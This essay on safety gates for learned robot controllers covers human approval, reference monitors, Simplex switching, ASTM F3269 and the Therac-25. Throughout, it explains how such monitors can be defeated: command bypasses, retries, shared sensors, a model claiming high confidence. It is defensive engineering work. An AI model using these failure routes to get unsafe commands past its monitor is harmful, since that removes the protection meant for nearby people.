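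Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes. Let $Y$ be what the automated system recommends and $X$ what the person does. If the person's choice alone determines the outcome, the person's share of causal responsibility is

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}, \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

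$H(X)$, the entropy of the person's actions, measures how hard they are to predict. $H(X \mid Y)$ measures how hard they are to predict once the recommendation is known. The share $H(X \mid Y)/H(X)$ is 0 if the recommendation determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a model recommends "go" or "stop" for each task of a robot, half the time each, and the operator follows both kinds of recommendation 90 percent of the time. The operator's actions are then also split evenly, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

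$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so the operator's share is 47 percent. An operator who follows the recommendations 99 percent of the time has a share of 8 percent.

Douer and Meyer then calculated the share for a perfectly rational person who knows how reliable the system is. Their example is an autonomous weapon that has to tell targets from other objects. The person's share drops below 20 percent when the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling them apart, and it is close to zero when the system is more than three times as good. A rational person mostly defers to a much better detector, so adding a person to such a system changes few of its decisions. The person's share is larger when the person and the designers care about different things. With a system three times as sensitive as the person, the share rises from under 10 percent to between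 40 and 50 percent if their thresholds for acting differ by a factor of more than ten. An operator who minds broken glasses far more than the designers did would overrule the robot more often.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested the measure. Participants sorted items into two classes with the help of automated classifiers of varying quality. The predicted shares correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how much they felt they had contributed. The one systematic departure was that participants who were poor at the task and had an excellent classifier relied on it less than they should have.

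Overruling a good system too often looks like the opposite of complacency, but it arose in a very different situation. The participants had to make every decision themselves, while the operator in Tempe had nothing to do for most of the drive. A human check can fail in either way, and a design that reduces one failure may encourage the other.

The measure has a weakness as a test for a real gate. An operator who studies every recommendation and approves them all because they are correct scores 0, as does one who clicks "approve" without looking. An operator who tosses a coin scores 1. The score reflects how actions and recommendations vary together in normal use, but the two operators who score 0 would behave differently only if the model made a mistake. An engineer could tell them apart by inserting deliberately bad recommendations, with the motors disconnected, and counting how many each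 operator refuses.

### Between advice and command

Most robots with people nearby fall somewhere between pure advice and unsupervised control.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If nobody responds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Agrees before anything moves | The robot waits | Far too slow for single commands; workable for whole tasks such as "pick up the cup" |
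| Veto within a time limit | Sees the plan and can cancel it before a deadline | The robot carries out the plan | The deadline may be shorter than the time a person needs to understand the plan |
| Supervision with a stop button | Watches, and stops the robot if necessary | The robot keeps moving | Attention lapses, and stopping is not always safe |
| Teleoperation with learned assistance | Steers the robot while a model adjusts the movement | Depends on the design: the robot may stop, or the model may continue alone | Person and model share each movement, so it is hard to tell whose error it was |

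Approval and veto can get the same score on Douer and Meyer's measure, because the person has the same information and the same final say in both. They acknowledge that their model ignores time, but for a robot arm, which of the two is safer depends on timing. If the operator is distracted for five seconds, an arm that needs approval stays still, while an arm with a two-second veto window moves before the operator can stop it.

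A model's authority can also change from one task to the next. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating language models that advise operators of industrial plants, defines three levels of authority. At the advisory level, a model may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling someone more senior, but may not issue instructions to manipulate the plant. At the supervised level, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. Under constrained autonomy, it may propose actions from a predefined set within fixed operating limits. The model's authority can shrink during an incident, for instance if a sensor becomes unreliable, but the model cannot gain authority by claiming that the situation requires it.

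Regulators draw the line in different places. At the time of the crash in Tempe, Arizona drew it by whether anyone sat in the car. An executive order that the governor had signed 17 days earlier required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars could bring themselves to a low-risk condition after a failure. Uber did not have to submit this statement because it had an operator in the car, so the state in effect accepted her presence as a substitute.

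The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by what the system does. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, level 2 covers teams of people and AI in which the system can carry out some actions itself, and level 3 covers more advanced automation. US law exempts some medical decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. An operator could not review the basis for joint targets that arrive 20 times a second, so a robot controller that sends them could not meet a similar condition.

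### Whether advice is safer

Limiting a doubtful model to advice does not necessarily make it safe. Misra and colleagues point out that a model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong response. For example, it might recognise that a chemical reactor is losing its cooling, then propose an intervention based on a faulty flow sensor. An operator who can see that the diagnosis is right has more reason to trust the recommended action. Their framework therefore evaluates the action separately, and a recommendation that fails any one of five mandatory checks gets no overall score, however good the explanation. The first release has two simulated plants and no results for any model, so it doesn't show how often models pair a correct diagnosis with a wrong response.

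Having a person in the loop can also become an excuse to leave out other protection. Google added automatic checks when it stopped asking people to carry out the model's recommendations. Uber ran its car with automatic braking switched off and relied on the operator to compensate. Douer and Meyer warn that people in such positions can bear legal liability and feel guilt for outcomes they had little power to change.

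The Tempe crash is evidence against relying on human supervision, but it is weak evidence about systems that only give advice. The car did not need its operator's approval to keep driving, so it drove on while she looked at her phone. Had it needed her consent, her distraction would have stopped it. An advisory system has this protection because nothing moves until someone acts on its recommendation. The protection is lost when people approve everything by habit. A person also cannot approve each command for a robot that needs 20 a second, so another machine has to check those commands.

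## What makes a gate on the command path independent

A gate must be right when the learned controller is wrong, and accuracy in normal operation does not guarantee this. A second neural network that uses the same camera, for example, might agree with the controller for months and then fail to detect a hand that the controller also missed.

Engineers can rely on a gate at those moments if it meets five conditions:

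- every command passes through the gate;
- the model cannot alter it;
- it is simple enough for people to verify;
- it fails closed, meaning that it blocks the model's commands when it breaks;
- its verdict does not rest on the model's own claims.

The first three come from computer security, where engineers had a similar problem with untrusted programs more than fifty years ago.

### The reference monitor

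In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a user could write a program that took over the operating system and read everyone's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a defence called a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

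If the gate on a robot is compared to a reference monitor, the learned controller corresponds to the user's program and the motors to the files. As Ammann (1994) notes in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, designers of security kernels (the software part of a reference monitor) assume that a malicious adversary wrote everything else on the machine. This assumption is useful even though a network is not malicious, because nobody can list all the ways in which a large network might err, and a gate that withstands the worst possible output also withstands errors nobody anticipated.

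Anderson applied his requirements to a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 with the operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each program to its own area of memory. But the operating system read and wrote files on a program's behalf, mostly with the register's check suspended, so the check did not run every time. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into the system several times. If they had failed, Anderson would have concluded only that its security was unknown. The security of a robot's gate that has never admitted a bad command in testing is also unknown, since the testers may not have tried the command that would get through.

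### What goes wrong without each condition

A gate's accuracy hardly matters if some commands bypass it. Suppose one command in a hundred bypasses the gate and one in ten of the model's commands is unsafe. At 20 Hz, an unsafe command then reaches the motors unchecked about every 50 seconds. Some bypasses, such as the separate route for finger commands in *WB-WAM*, are easy to find on a wiring diagram. A change in gain is less obvious. In a PD controller, a message that doubles the gain $K_p$ doubles the torque from the same position error, and a gate that checks only target positions would miss the change.

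The second condition fails if the model's software can write to the memory where the gate keeps its limits. A stray write could then turn a speed cap of 0.25 metres a second into 2.5. Developers can also change the limits by accident if one update installs both new model weights and new gate settings.

If nobody can verify a gate, its correctness is in doubt, just as the controller's is. Ammann notes that the source code of a traffic light controller can exceed 10 megabytes, although the rules for a safe junction fit on a page or two. If those rules are put in a small kernel, only the kernel needs the most rigorous analysis. A kernel as complex as the software around it would have little practical advantage.

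Anderson assumed working hardware, so his list does not cover what happens when the monitor breaks. Failing closed is closer to a principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which bases access on permission rather than exclusion. If a motor drive moves an arm only while approvals from the gate keep arriving, the arm stops when the gate crashes. If the gate instead sends a veto whenever it finds a bad command, a crash lets every command through. A humanoid still needs commands to keep its balance, so its fallback controller has to keep running after the gate fails and should not depend on the same computer.

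The last condition rules out the gate Wan and colleagues describe, which waives its check when the model reports high confidence. A model that always reports maximum confidence would bypass that gate entirely, and neural networks can be very confident when they are wrong. The gate can still use information from the model to become stricter. If the model suggests that only slow movements are appropriate, the gate can block fast ones it would otherwise have allowed, because this only removes commands from a set that was already safe.

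### Which rules a gate can enforce

Even a gate that meets all five conditions can enforce only certain kinds of rules. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. If $P$ is the set of executions that obey the rule, $\sigma$ is an execution that breaks it, and $\sigma_{[..i]}$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$, then

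$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma_{[..i]}\,\tau \notin P$$

Every violation of such a rule happens at a definite step $i$, and no continuation $\tau$ can undo it. "The gripper never exceeds 0.25 metres a second" is a rule of this kind. "The arm eventually puts the cup on the tray" is not, because however long the arm has taken, it might still do so. A gate therefore cannot ensure that a robot completes its task. It also cannot enforce a requirement such as "fewer than one accident in a million hours", because that concerns the rate over many runs and the gate has data only from the current one.

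Rushby (1989) concluded in *Kernels for Safety?* that a kernel can guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. In Ammann's summary of Rushby's argument, the rule the kernel enforces must hold after every possible sequence of operations, inside or outside the kernel, and may refer only to variables the kernel controls.

This second requirement is a problem for robots, since no gate controls where people walk. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) addresses a similar problem in computer security. It separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce "every request gets a delivery within three time units", although that is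 also a safety property, because the violation occurs when the clock ticks, and nothing can prevent the tick.

The rule "The arm stays still for three seconds after somebody crosses a light beam" is like the login rule, at least if the arm is already stationary. "The gripper never touches a person" is more like the delivery rule, because a person can walk into a stationary arm, and a moving arm takes time to stop after the gate refuses its next command. An arm moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 centimetres to stop. If the gate doesn't act until a hand is 5 centimetres away, it can detect the collision but can't prevent it.

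The solution is to apply the rule earlier, to commands the gate can refuse. The gate lets the robot execute only viable commands, which are those that leave the robot safe and the fallback able to keep it safe. This rule still needs an assumption about how fast people move, which engineers have to justify separately.

Schneider's monitors can also be combined, so one that enforces a speed cap and another that keeps the arm out of a zone will together enforce both rules. Making a monitor stricter never breaks a safety property, but the strictest possible monitor refuses every command. Basin and colleagues also mention more powerful models, by Ligatti and others, in which the monitor can insert and suppress actions. A gate with a fallback controller is closer to these, because it can apply the brakes as well as refuse a command.

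### Ten tries at a 5 percent test

A gate usually has to judge from noisy measurements whether a command is viable, so it will sometimes be wrong. Wan and colleagues ask when its error rate holds regardless of the model behind it. Their preprint is marked draft 0.5 and has not been peer reviewed, but the central argument is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose a gate tests commands one at a time and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5 percent of the time. The arm is in a corner where every movement the model might propose would hit something. The model proposes a movement, the gate refuses it, and the software asks the model for another. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ unsafe commands gets through is

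$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

This comes to 0.40 for ten tries and 0.92 for fifty. The model does not need to be adversarial, because trying different commands is enough.

The chance that at least one test fails over repeated tries depends on how the failures are related. If all the tests rely on one camera image and fail together, ten tries are no riskier than one. If each test has a 5 percent chance of failing and no two fail at the same time, the probabilities add up to 50 percent after ten tries and 100 percent after twenty. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related has to assume this worst case.

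Forbidding retries helps but may not be enough. Suppose the model and the gate use the same camera image, and noise in that image makes a gap appear between two glasses. The model searches for a gap, so the first command it proposes may be one that the gate misjudges. The 5 percent figure applies to commands chosen independently of the noise, but noise in the shared image affects which command the model chooses.

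### Approving a set before the model chooses

To address this, Wan and colleagues have the gate compute the whole set of commands it will accept before the model's proposal can influence the result. The relevant error rate is then the probability that this set contains at least one non-viable command.

Suppose a gate measures the distance to a glass as 30 centimetres, and its measurements are off by more than 4 centimetres in one decision per thousand. It approves every movement that ends less than 26 centimetres ahead. If the error is within 4 centimetres, none of these movements reaches the glass. The risk of hitting the glass is therefore at most one in a thousand, whether the model tries one command or fifty.

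Let $\hat A$ be the approved set and $V$ the set of commands that are viable in the robot's true state. The theorem is that, over all possible models,

$$\sup\, P(\text{the robot executes a non-viable command}) = P(\hat A \not\subseteq V)$$

If no command can bypass the gate, every command from the model that the robot executes is in $\hat A$. The probability that such a command is non-viable is therefore at most the probability that $\hat A$ contains a non-viable command. Conversely, whenever $\hat A$ contains a non-viable command, some model would propose it, so for the worst model the two probabilities are equal. If the model proposes a command outside $\hat A$, the fallback takes over, and its safety is a separate question.

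The theorem shows that a guarantee covering every model requires a correct set. A robot can still be safe without a correct set, because a non-viable command only lacks a guarantee, and the robot may execute it without hurting anyone.

Over $T$ steps, the risks add up. If $\alpha_t$ bounds the probability of a wrong set at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the residual risk that the design itself is wrong (worn brakes might take longer to stop the arm than the designers calculated), then

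$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta$$

A 20 Hz controller outputs 72,000 commands an hour. If each command carries a risk of one in a million, the risks sum to 0.072, so the bound allows up to a 7.2 percent chance of a violation every hour, plus $\eta$. The real figure may be much lower, partly because wrong sets are likely to occur on consecutive commands. Still, a risk of one in a million per command would not be safe enough for a robot that works next to people all day. To bring the sum down to 0.1 percent an hour, the gate could be wrong only about 1.4 times in a hundred million decisions.

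Wan and colleagues offer a way to avoid this sum. Their gate maintains a region that should contain the robot's true state, and approves only commands that are viable everywhere in that region. If the gate checks commands with a fixed calculation and no random sampling, the check adds no risk of its own. The bound is then $\Gamma + \eta$, where $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state leaves the region at any time during the run. If $\Gamma$ is one in ten thousand for an hour's work, the bound for that hour is the same however many decisions the gate makes.

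Justifying $\Gamma$ is the hard part, and the retry mistake can recur there in another form. If a gate estimates 13 independent quantities, each with a 95 percent interval, all 13 intervals are correct together only 51 percent of the time. The preprint also proves a limit for gates that cannot distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, however careful the calculation.

### Retraining without a new safety argument

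Neither bound depends on the model, so developers can retrain or replace it, even during a run, without redoing the safety argument. The Siemens team, for example, could have kept one safety argument through all its retraining of π0.5 if its robots had had such a gate. A worse model would make the robot stop more often and finish fewer tasks, but the upper limit on violations would stay the same.

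A gate's independence depends on it having no bypass, computing its set of allowed commands without trusting the model, and having a fallback that works from every state that approved commands can lead to. The gate's error rate must also hold whatever the model does, which is probably the easiest assumption to break without noticing. Suppose engineers measure the errors of the gate's camera on recordings of a model that always moved the robot's arm over the glasses on a table. After retraining, the model moves the arm between the glasses, where reflections make the camera less accurate, so the measured error rate no longer applies even though the gate is unchanged. Wan and colleagues warn about calibrating on the behaviour of a single system. To retrain freely, engineers have to validate the gate's sensors everywhere the robot could go, including places the current model never sends it.

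The preprint reports no experiments and leaves it to others to compute which commands are viable. Its theorem covers only one gate, so the risk calculation would need redoing for a humanoid with separate gates for its body and fingers. The preprint is more useful as a checklist for a safety argument than as evidence that any particular robot is safe.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. Only eleven of the machines were in use. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

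AECL helped build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, around machines that had hardware safety interlocks and could work without a computer. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL gave more of this safety work to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks.

One person wrote the software over several years. The same software set up the machine, checked the setup and turned on the beam. Its tasks shared variables without proper synchronisation, so the result could depend on which task ran first. Such errors played an important part in the accidents. In robot terms, the gate was part of the controller, so a fault in one could disable the other.

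After the Therac-25 accidents, people found related faults in the software of the Therac-20, which had injured nobody because it still had hardware interlocks. This is unusually direct evidence for an independent gate, although the machines differed in other ways and the faults were not identical. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on a single cause, and AECL's handling of the reports also did harm. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the company claimed that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April, and it overdosed another patient four days later.

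AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of $10^{-11}$ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

One of the later repairs to the Therac-25 was a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent mechanism that protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It detects the radiation directly, so it works even if the software's record of the machine's state is wrong. About thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still use.

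### What the gate and the model share

A gate can be separate from the learned controller in its sensors, computer, power supply, software and design team. Anything the two share is a possible source of common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats both.

A gate that relies on the controller's camera will miss any hand the camera misses. Adding a second sensor helps, but the two sensors can interfere with each other. The risk of interference was one reason the Volvo's automatic braking was off in the Tempe crash.

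If the gate and the model share a computer, a crash can stop both. The gate may also have to wait for the processor while the model runs, and a check that takes 2 milliseconds is of little use if it starts 100 milliseconds late. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed building secure systems partly from physically separate components. Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, instead designed a kernel to run among application and system software that may be unreliable. Their design doesn't need a separate computer, but a processor fault can still stop both the kernel and the other software.

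If the controller and the gate share a power supply, a single voltage dip can restart both at once. Traffic lights have a separate hardware device called the Malfunction Management Unit, which checks the signals for conflicts, monitors the power supply for spikes and low voltage, and puts the junction into a flashing mode if it finds a fault. It can also detect conflicting green lights caused by a short circuit after the controller has sent a safe command. On a robot, a gate that checks only the command would miss the equivalent fault in a motor drive.

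When two components share software, a mistake in it affects both. AECL reused routines from the Therac-6 in two later radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and Therac-25, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 also contained Therac-20 routines. If a robot's gate and controller use the same code to calculate the gripper's position from the joint angles, an error in that code will give both the same wrong position.

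Having a different team build the gate makes it less likely that the gate and the controller contain the same programming error. But according to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions. If two teams work from the same list of hazards and the list leaves out the robot's elbow, both may build components that ignore it. Having the second team draw up its own list would help.

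A fully separate gate, however, usually has less information. In Ammann's example, a traffic engineer requires six seconds between the end of one green light and the start of a conflicting one. The Malfunction Management Unit applies the same minimum of 2.6 seconds to every junction, so it accepts a gap of five seconds. A kernel inside the controller has the engineer's settings and would reject it. Ammann therefore recommends both. A robot could similarly have a simple speed limit on separate hardware, which works even if the main computer fails. A more detailed gate on the main computer could use a map of the table to keep the arm away from the wine glass.

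## Gates that switch to a fallback controller

A switching gate passes a learned controller's commands through unchanged until one would put the robot in a state from which the fallback controller could not recover it. The gate then disconnects the learned controller and puts the fallback in charge. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to Seto and colleagues, who named it the Simplex architecture in a 1998 paper, and to Sha, who in a 2001 paper described it as using simplicity to control complexity. The 1998 paper was about upgrading control software while a machine keeps running, and retraining a learned controller poses much the same problem.

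For example, a delivery robot might drive down a hospital corridor behind a slower cart. A learned controller sets the robot's speed and steering, and the fallback controller only brakes in a straight line.

### The switching rule

At every check, a Simplex gate goes through the same steps:

1. Measure the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as the robot's speed and the gap to the cart.
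2. Read the command that the learned controller proposes.
3. If the learned controller is in charge, predict where its command would lead by the next check. If the fallback could still keep the robot safe from there, send the command to the motors. Otherwise, put the fallback in charge.
4. If the fallback is in charge, send its command instead, and test whether the learned controller may take over again.

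Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, put step 3 into symbols. Let $f(s, a)$ be the state that follows state $s$ if the robot executes command $a$, let $\beta(s)$ be the fallback's command, and let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set of states that contains nothing unsafe and that the robot never leaves under the fallback:

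$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \varnothing$$

The gate has to switch whenever $f(s, a)$ is outside $R$, so it admits only viable commands. In the corridor, $R$ contains every combination of gap and speed from which full braking stops the robot before it reaches the cart. A robot half a metre from the cart and closing at 2 metres a second has not yet collided, but it is already outside $R$ unless it can brake very hard.

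Most of the difficulty is in working out $R$, or at least a smaller region that certainly lies inside it.

### ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM International turned this design into a standard practice, F3269, for aircraft with software that can't be certified in the usual way. It published the first edition in 2017 and the second, F3269-21, in 2021. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the second edition as it stood during balloting, so the published wording may differ in places. ASTM calls the approach run-time assurance (RTA) and has its own names for the parts.

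| Name in F3269 | What it does | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Does the job, without sufficient proof that it is safe | The learned controller |
| Input Manager | Checks incoming data for validity and consistency | Rejects a distance reading that jumps by five metres between scans |
| Safety Monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects which controller is in charge | Compares the gap with a threshold |
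| RTA Switch | Connects the selected controller to the output | Passes one set of commands to the motor drives |
| Recovery Function | Keeps the machine in a safe state | Brakes in a straight line |

The monitor may check the learned controller's output directly, or only the behaviour of the whole machine. A monitor that checks only behaviour detects a bad command only after the robot has begun to act on it, so it needs wider margins.

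The standard makes two main demands. First, every component of the gate must have the assurance level that the learned function would have needed without the gate. Aviation grades assurance from A downwards, so if the learned function would have needed level A, the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need it too. The gate still saves effort because, as with Ammann's traffic light kernel, there is much less software to verify. Second, the fallback must be safe everywhere the learned controller operates, though it may perform worse.

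The other requirement is that every operating point has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the machine safe. Where either is missing, the developer has to build it or forbid operation there. If engineers have verified the delivery robot's braking only on level floors, the robot has no fallback on a ramp and must stay off ramps, however well the learned controller drives on them. The same check would also have revealed that the elbow of Agarwal's robot arm was unguarded.

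A robot may need several monitors, and their selections can conflict. A distance monitor might select braking while a battery monitor selects a return to the charger. F3269 requires a clear order of priority, so that the switch always receives a single selection, but it leaves the order to the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration between monitors among the problems that need more research.

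### How much room the robot needs

Suppose the delivery robot must always stay more than a distance $D$ behind the cart. The monitor measures the gap every $\tau$ seconds. Let $v$ be the highest possible closing speed (the robot's top speed minus the cart's lowest), and let $A$ be the deceleration the fallback achieves.

In the worst case, the gap is only just large enough to pass a check, and the learned controller drives at full speed straight afterwards. Until the next check, the gap shrinks by $v\tau$. Then the fallback brakes. The closing speed falls steadily to zero over $v/A$ seconds and averages $v/2$, so the gap shrinks by another $v^2/(2A)$. The learned controller may therefore stay in charge only while

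$$\text{gap} > D + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2A}$$

With $D$ at 0.5 metres, a closing speed of 2 metres a second, a check every 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the threshold is $0.5 + 0.2 + 2 = 2.7$ metres. Checking only every 0.5 seconds raises the threshold to 3.5 metres.

Assuming the highest closing speed at all times is simple but wasteful. If the cart keeps a steady speed and the monitor also measures the current closing speed $u$, it only has to allow for what the robot could do before the next check. With a maximum acceleration $a$, the threshold becomes

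$$D + u\tau + \frac{a\tau^2}{2} + \frac{(u + a\tau)^2}{2A}$$

At a closing speed of 1 metre per second, with $a$ at 1 metre per second squared, this comes to 1.21 metres instead of 2.7. The drawback is that the gate now depends on a speed measurement as well as a distance.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general rule for gates of this kind at NASA, using software that checks every step of a proof. Let $S$ be the safety requirement, $M$ the monitor's condition for leaving the learned controller in charge, and $G$ a condition under which the fallback is sure to work. The machine stays safe indefinitely if

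- $S$ is true at the start, and so is $M$ or $G$;
- whenever the learned controller runs from a safe state, with a check of $M$ at least every $\tau$ seconds, $S$ stays true and the run ends with $M$ or $G$ true;
- from any state where $G$ is true, the fallback keeps $S$ true however long it runs.

The learned controller can be a black box, as long as its commands stay within stated limits such as a top speed. If the fallback controller is to hand control back to the learned one, the proof also requires that it do so only in states where $M$ is true. A separate rule can establish that some run returns the machine to such a state, but not that every run does.

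Slagel and colleagues apply the rule to one drone following another, which is the corridor problem in the air. Their printed threshold, however, differs from the one derived above. In the same symbols it is

$$\text{gap} > D + v\,t_\tau - \frac{A}{2}t_\tau^2, \qquad t_\tau = \tau + \frac{v}{A}$$

and multiplying it out leaves $D + v^2/(2A) - A\tau^2/2$. The distance $v\tau$ has cancelled, so the required gap gets smaller as the checks become rarer. With a check every 0.5 seconds, the corridor robot would need only 2.375 metres. It could pass a check at 2.4 metres, travel a metre closer before the next one, and have 1.4 metres left for a stop that takes 2. The formula in effect starts the braking at the moment of the check that the robot passed, not at the following one.

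This may just be a misprint. A neighbouring condition must also be wrong, because it compares a position with a time. Another example in the paper, about keeping an aircraft inside a circular area, does add the distance flown between checks. The machine-checked version is in NASA's public proof library. Anyone building a gate should derive the inequality for their own robot instead of copying it.

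### Switching too late

The threshold assumes the fallback brakes as hard as expected. If a wet floor cuts the deceleration from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared, stopping takes 2.5 metres instead of 2, and the robot uses up its half-metre margin.

It also assumes that the fallback starts on time. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that automatically generates a robot's switching logic, with a proof that the result is safe. In a test, a simulated drone flew about 1,500 kilometres between random points in a model city over 104 hours. The fallback took over and averted a potential failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, each time because the computer did not run the fallback soon enough after the monitor had correctly switched to it. If the two counts do not overlap, the fallback started too late in about one switch in four.

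The proof was correct, but it requires the fallback to run at least once in every monitoring period, which the ordinary operating system running the simulation did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would have avoided the crashes, but they left that for later work. The practical lesson for a robot is to measure the delay from the sensor reading to the first braking current with the computer under full load, and to set the threshold to allow for the longest delay.

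### Handing control back

Suppose the corridor gate returns control to the learned controller as soon as the gap exceeds 2.7 metres. The fallback brakes, the gap opens to 2.71 metres, the learned controller speeds up, and at the next check the fallback brakes again. With ten checks a second, the robot could change controllers ten times a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, makes the motion jerky and wears out brakes and gears.

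The original Simplex designs avoided chattering because, according to Phan and colleagues, a controller that had proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it by hand. That is reasonable after a failed software upgrade but impractical for a delivery robot, which would need a technician whenever it got close to a cart.

SOTER automatically returns control to the learned controller and assumes nothing about that controller except the range of commands it can output. The monitor runs every $\Delta$ seconds, and the fallback takes over as soon as some sequence of commands could make the robot unsafe within $2\Delta$. The look-ahead covers two periods because one may pass before the next check and another before the fallback runs. Control returns only in a region where no sequence of commands could make the robot unsafe within $2\Delta$, so the learned controller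 then keeps control for at least one period.

One period is short, and designers can choose a stricter condition for returning control. SOTER's battery gate lands the drone when the worst possible drain over the next two periods would leave too little charge for a safe landing. It returns control only once the battery is above 85 percent.

Phan and colleagues propose two other rules. Their simulated rover, which brakes for obstacles, uses a distance margin. It drives at up to 0.8 metres a second, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, and has to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, plus a centimetre for the blind spots between its sensors. Braking from full speed takes another 0.2 metres, so the fallback takes over if the next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The learned controller gets control back only at 0.81 metres. The rover needs five steps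 at top speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so at least four steps pass before another switch.

The other rule simulates the learned controller over the next few steps and returns control to it if the simulation contains no switch to the fallback. This usually permits an earlier return than SOTER's rule, which has to allow for every possible command, including absurd ones the learned controller would never output. The simulation relies on the learned controller, but only to decide when to end an intervention. The ordinary switching check must also pass before control returns, and it continues afterwards, so a wrong prediction causes an extra switch rather than a collision.

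A learned controller that regains control unchanged may repeat its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain theirs while the fallback is driving. The network continues to propose commands, which go only to a simulation, and the training penalises those that would have triggered a switch. Of 10,000 rover runs, 456 contained a switch, and these provided about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network without the gate from 1,000 starting points. After retraining, the number of runs that reached a state where the gate would have switched fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these results show improvement only on a familiar course.

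They also found that training a network behind a gate can leave it dependent on the gate. In one simulated-pendulum experiment, the software replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained the network on the replacement. When tested afterwards, these networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while networks penalized for their own bad commands during training did so in none. The replacements kept the consequences of bad commands out of the training data, so the networks could not learn to avoid them. A team that collects training data on a gated robot should record both the commands the model proposes and the commands the motors receive.

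### Checking an escape plan instead of a fallback

For many robots, nobody can work out the recoverable region. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that engineers can compute a fallback and its switching rule directly if the machine's equations and limits are linear, but have no direct method otherwise. Their method checks one concrete escape plan at a time while the machine runs, instead of verifying the fallback in advance.

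In the corridor, the plan could be "execute the proposed command for 0.1 seconds, then brake fully and stay put". At every check, an unverified planner produces a plan like this, which always starts with the learned controller's proposed command. A decision module then simulates the plan. If the robot would stay safe throughout the plan and while repeating its last command forever, the module stores the plan and the robot executes its first command. If the plan fails this test or the simulation takes too long, the module discards the plan and the robot executes the next command of the previously stored one.

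The safety proof is a short induction. The robot starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always available. The decision module must be correct, including its model of how the robot and everything around it move, but the learned controller and the planner need not be. Each plan must also end with a command that is safe to repeat forever. Standing still usually qualifies for a wheeled robot, but not for a robot that falls over when it stops.

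Mehmood and colleagues also prove that such a gate is transparent, meaning that it always lets the learned controller's command through, if the learned controller proposes only recoverable commands, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. The safety theorem alone would also hold for a gate that rejects every command from the learned controller.

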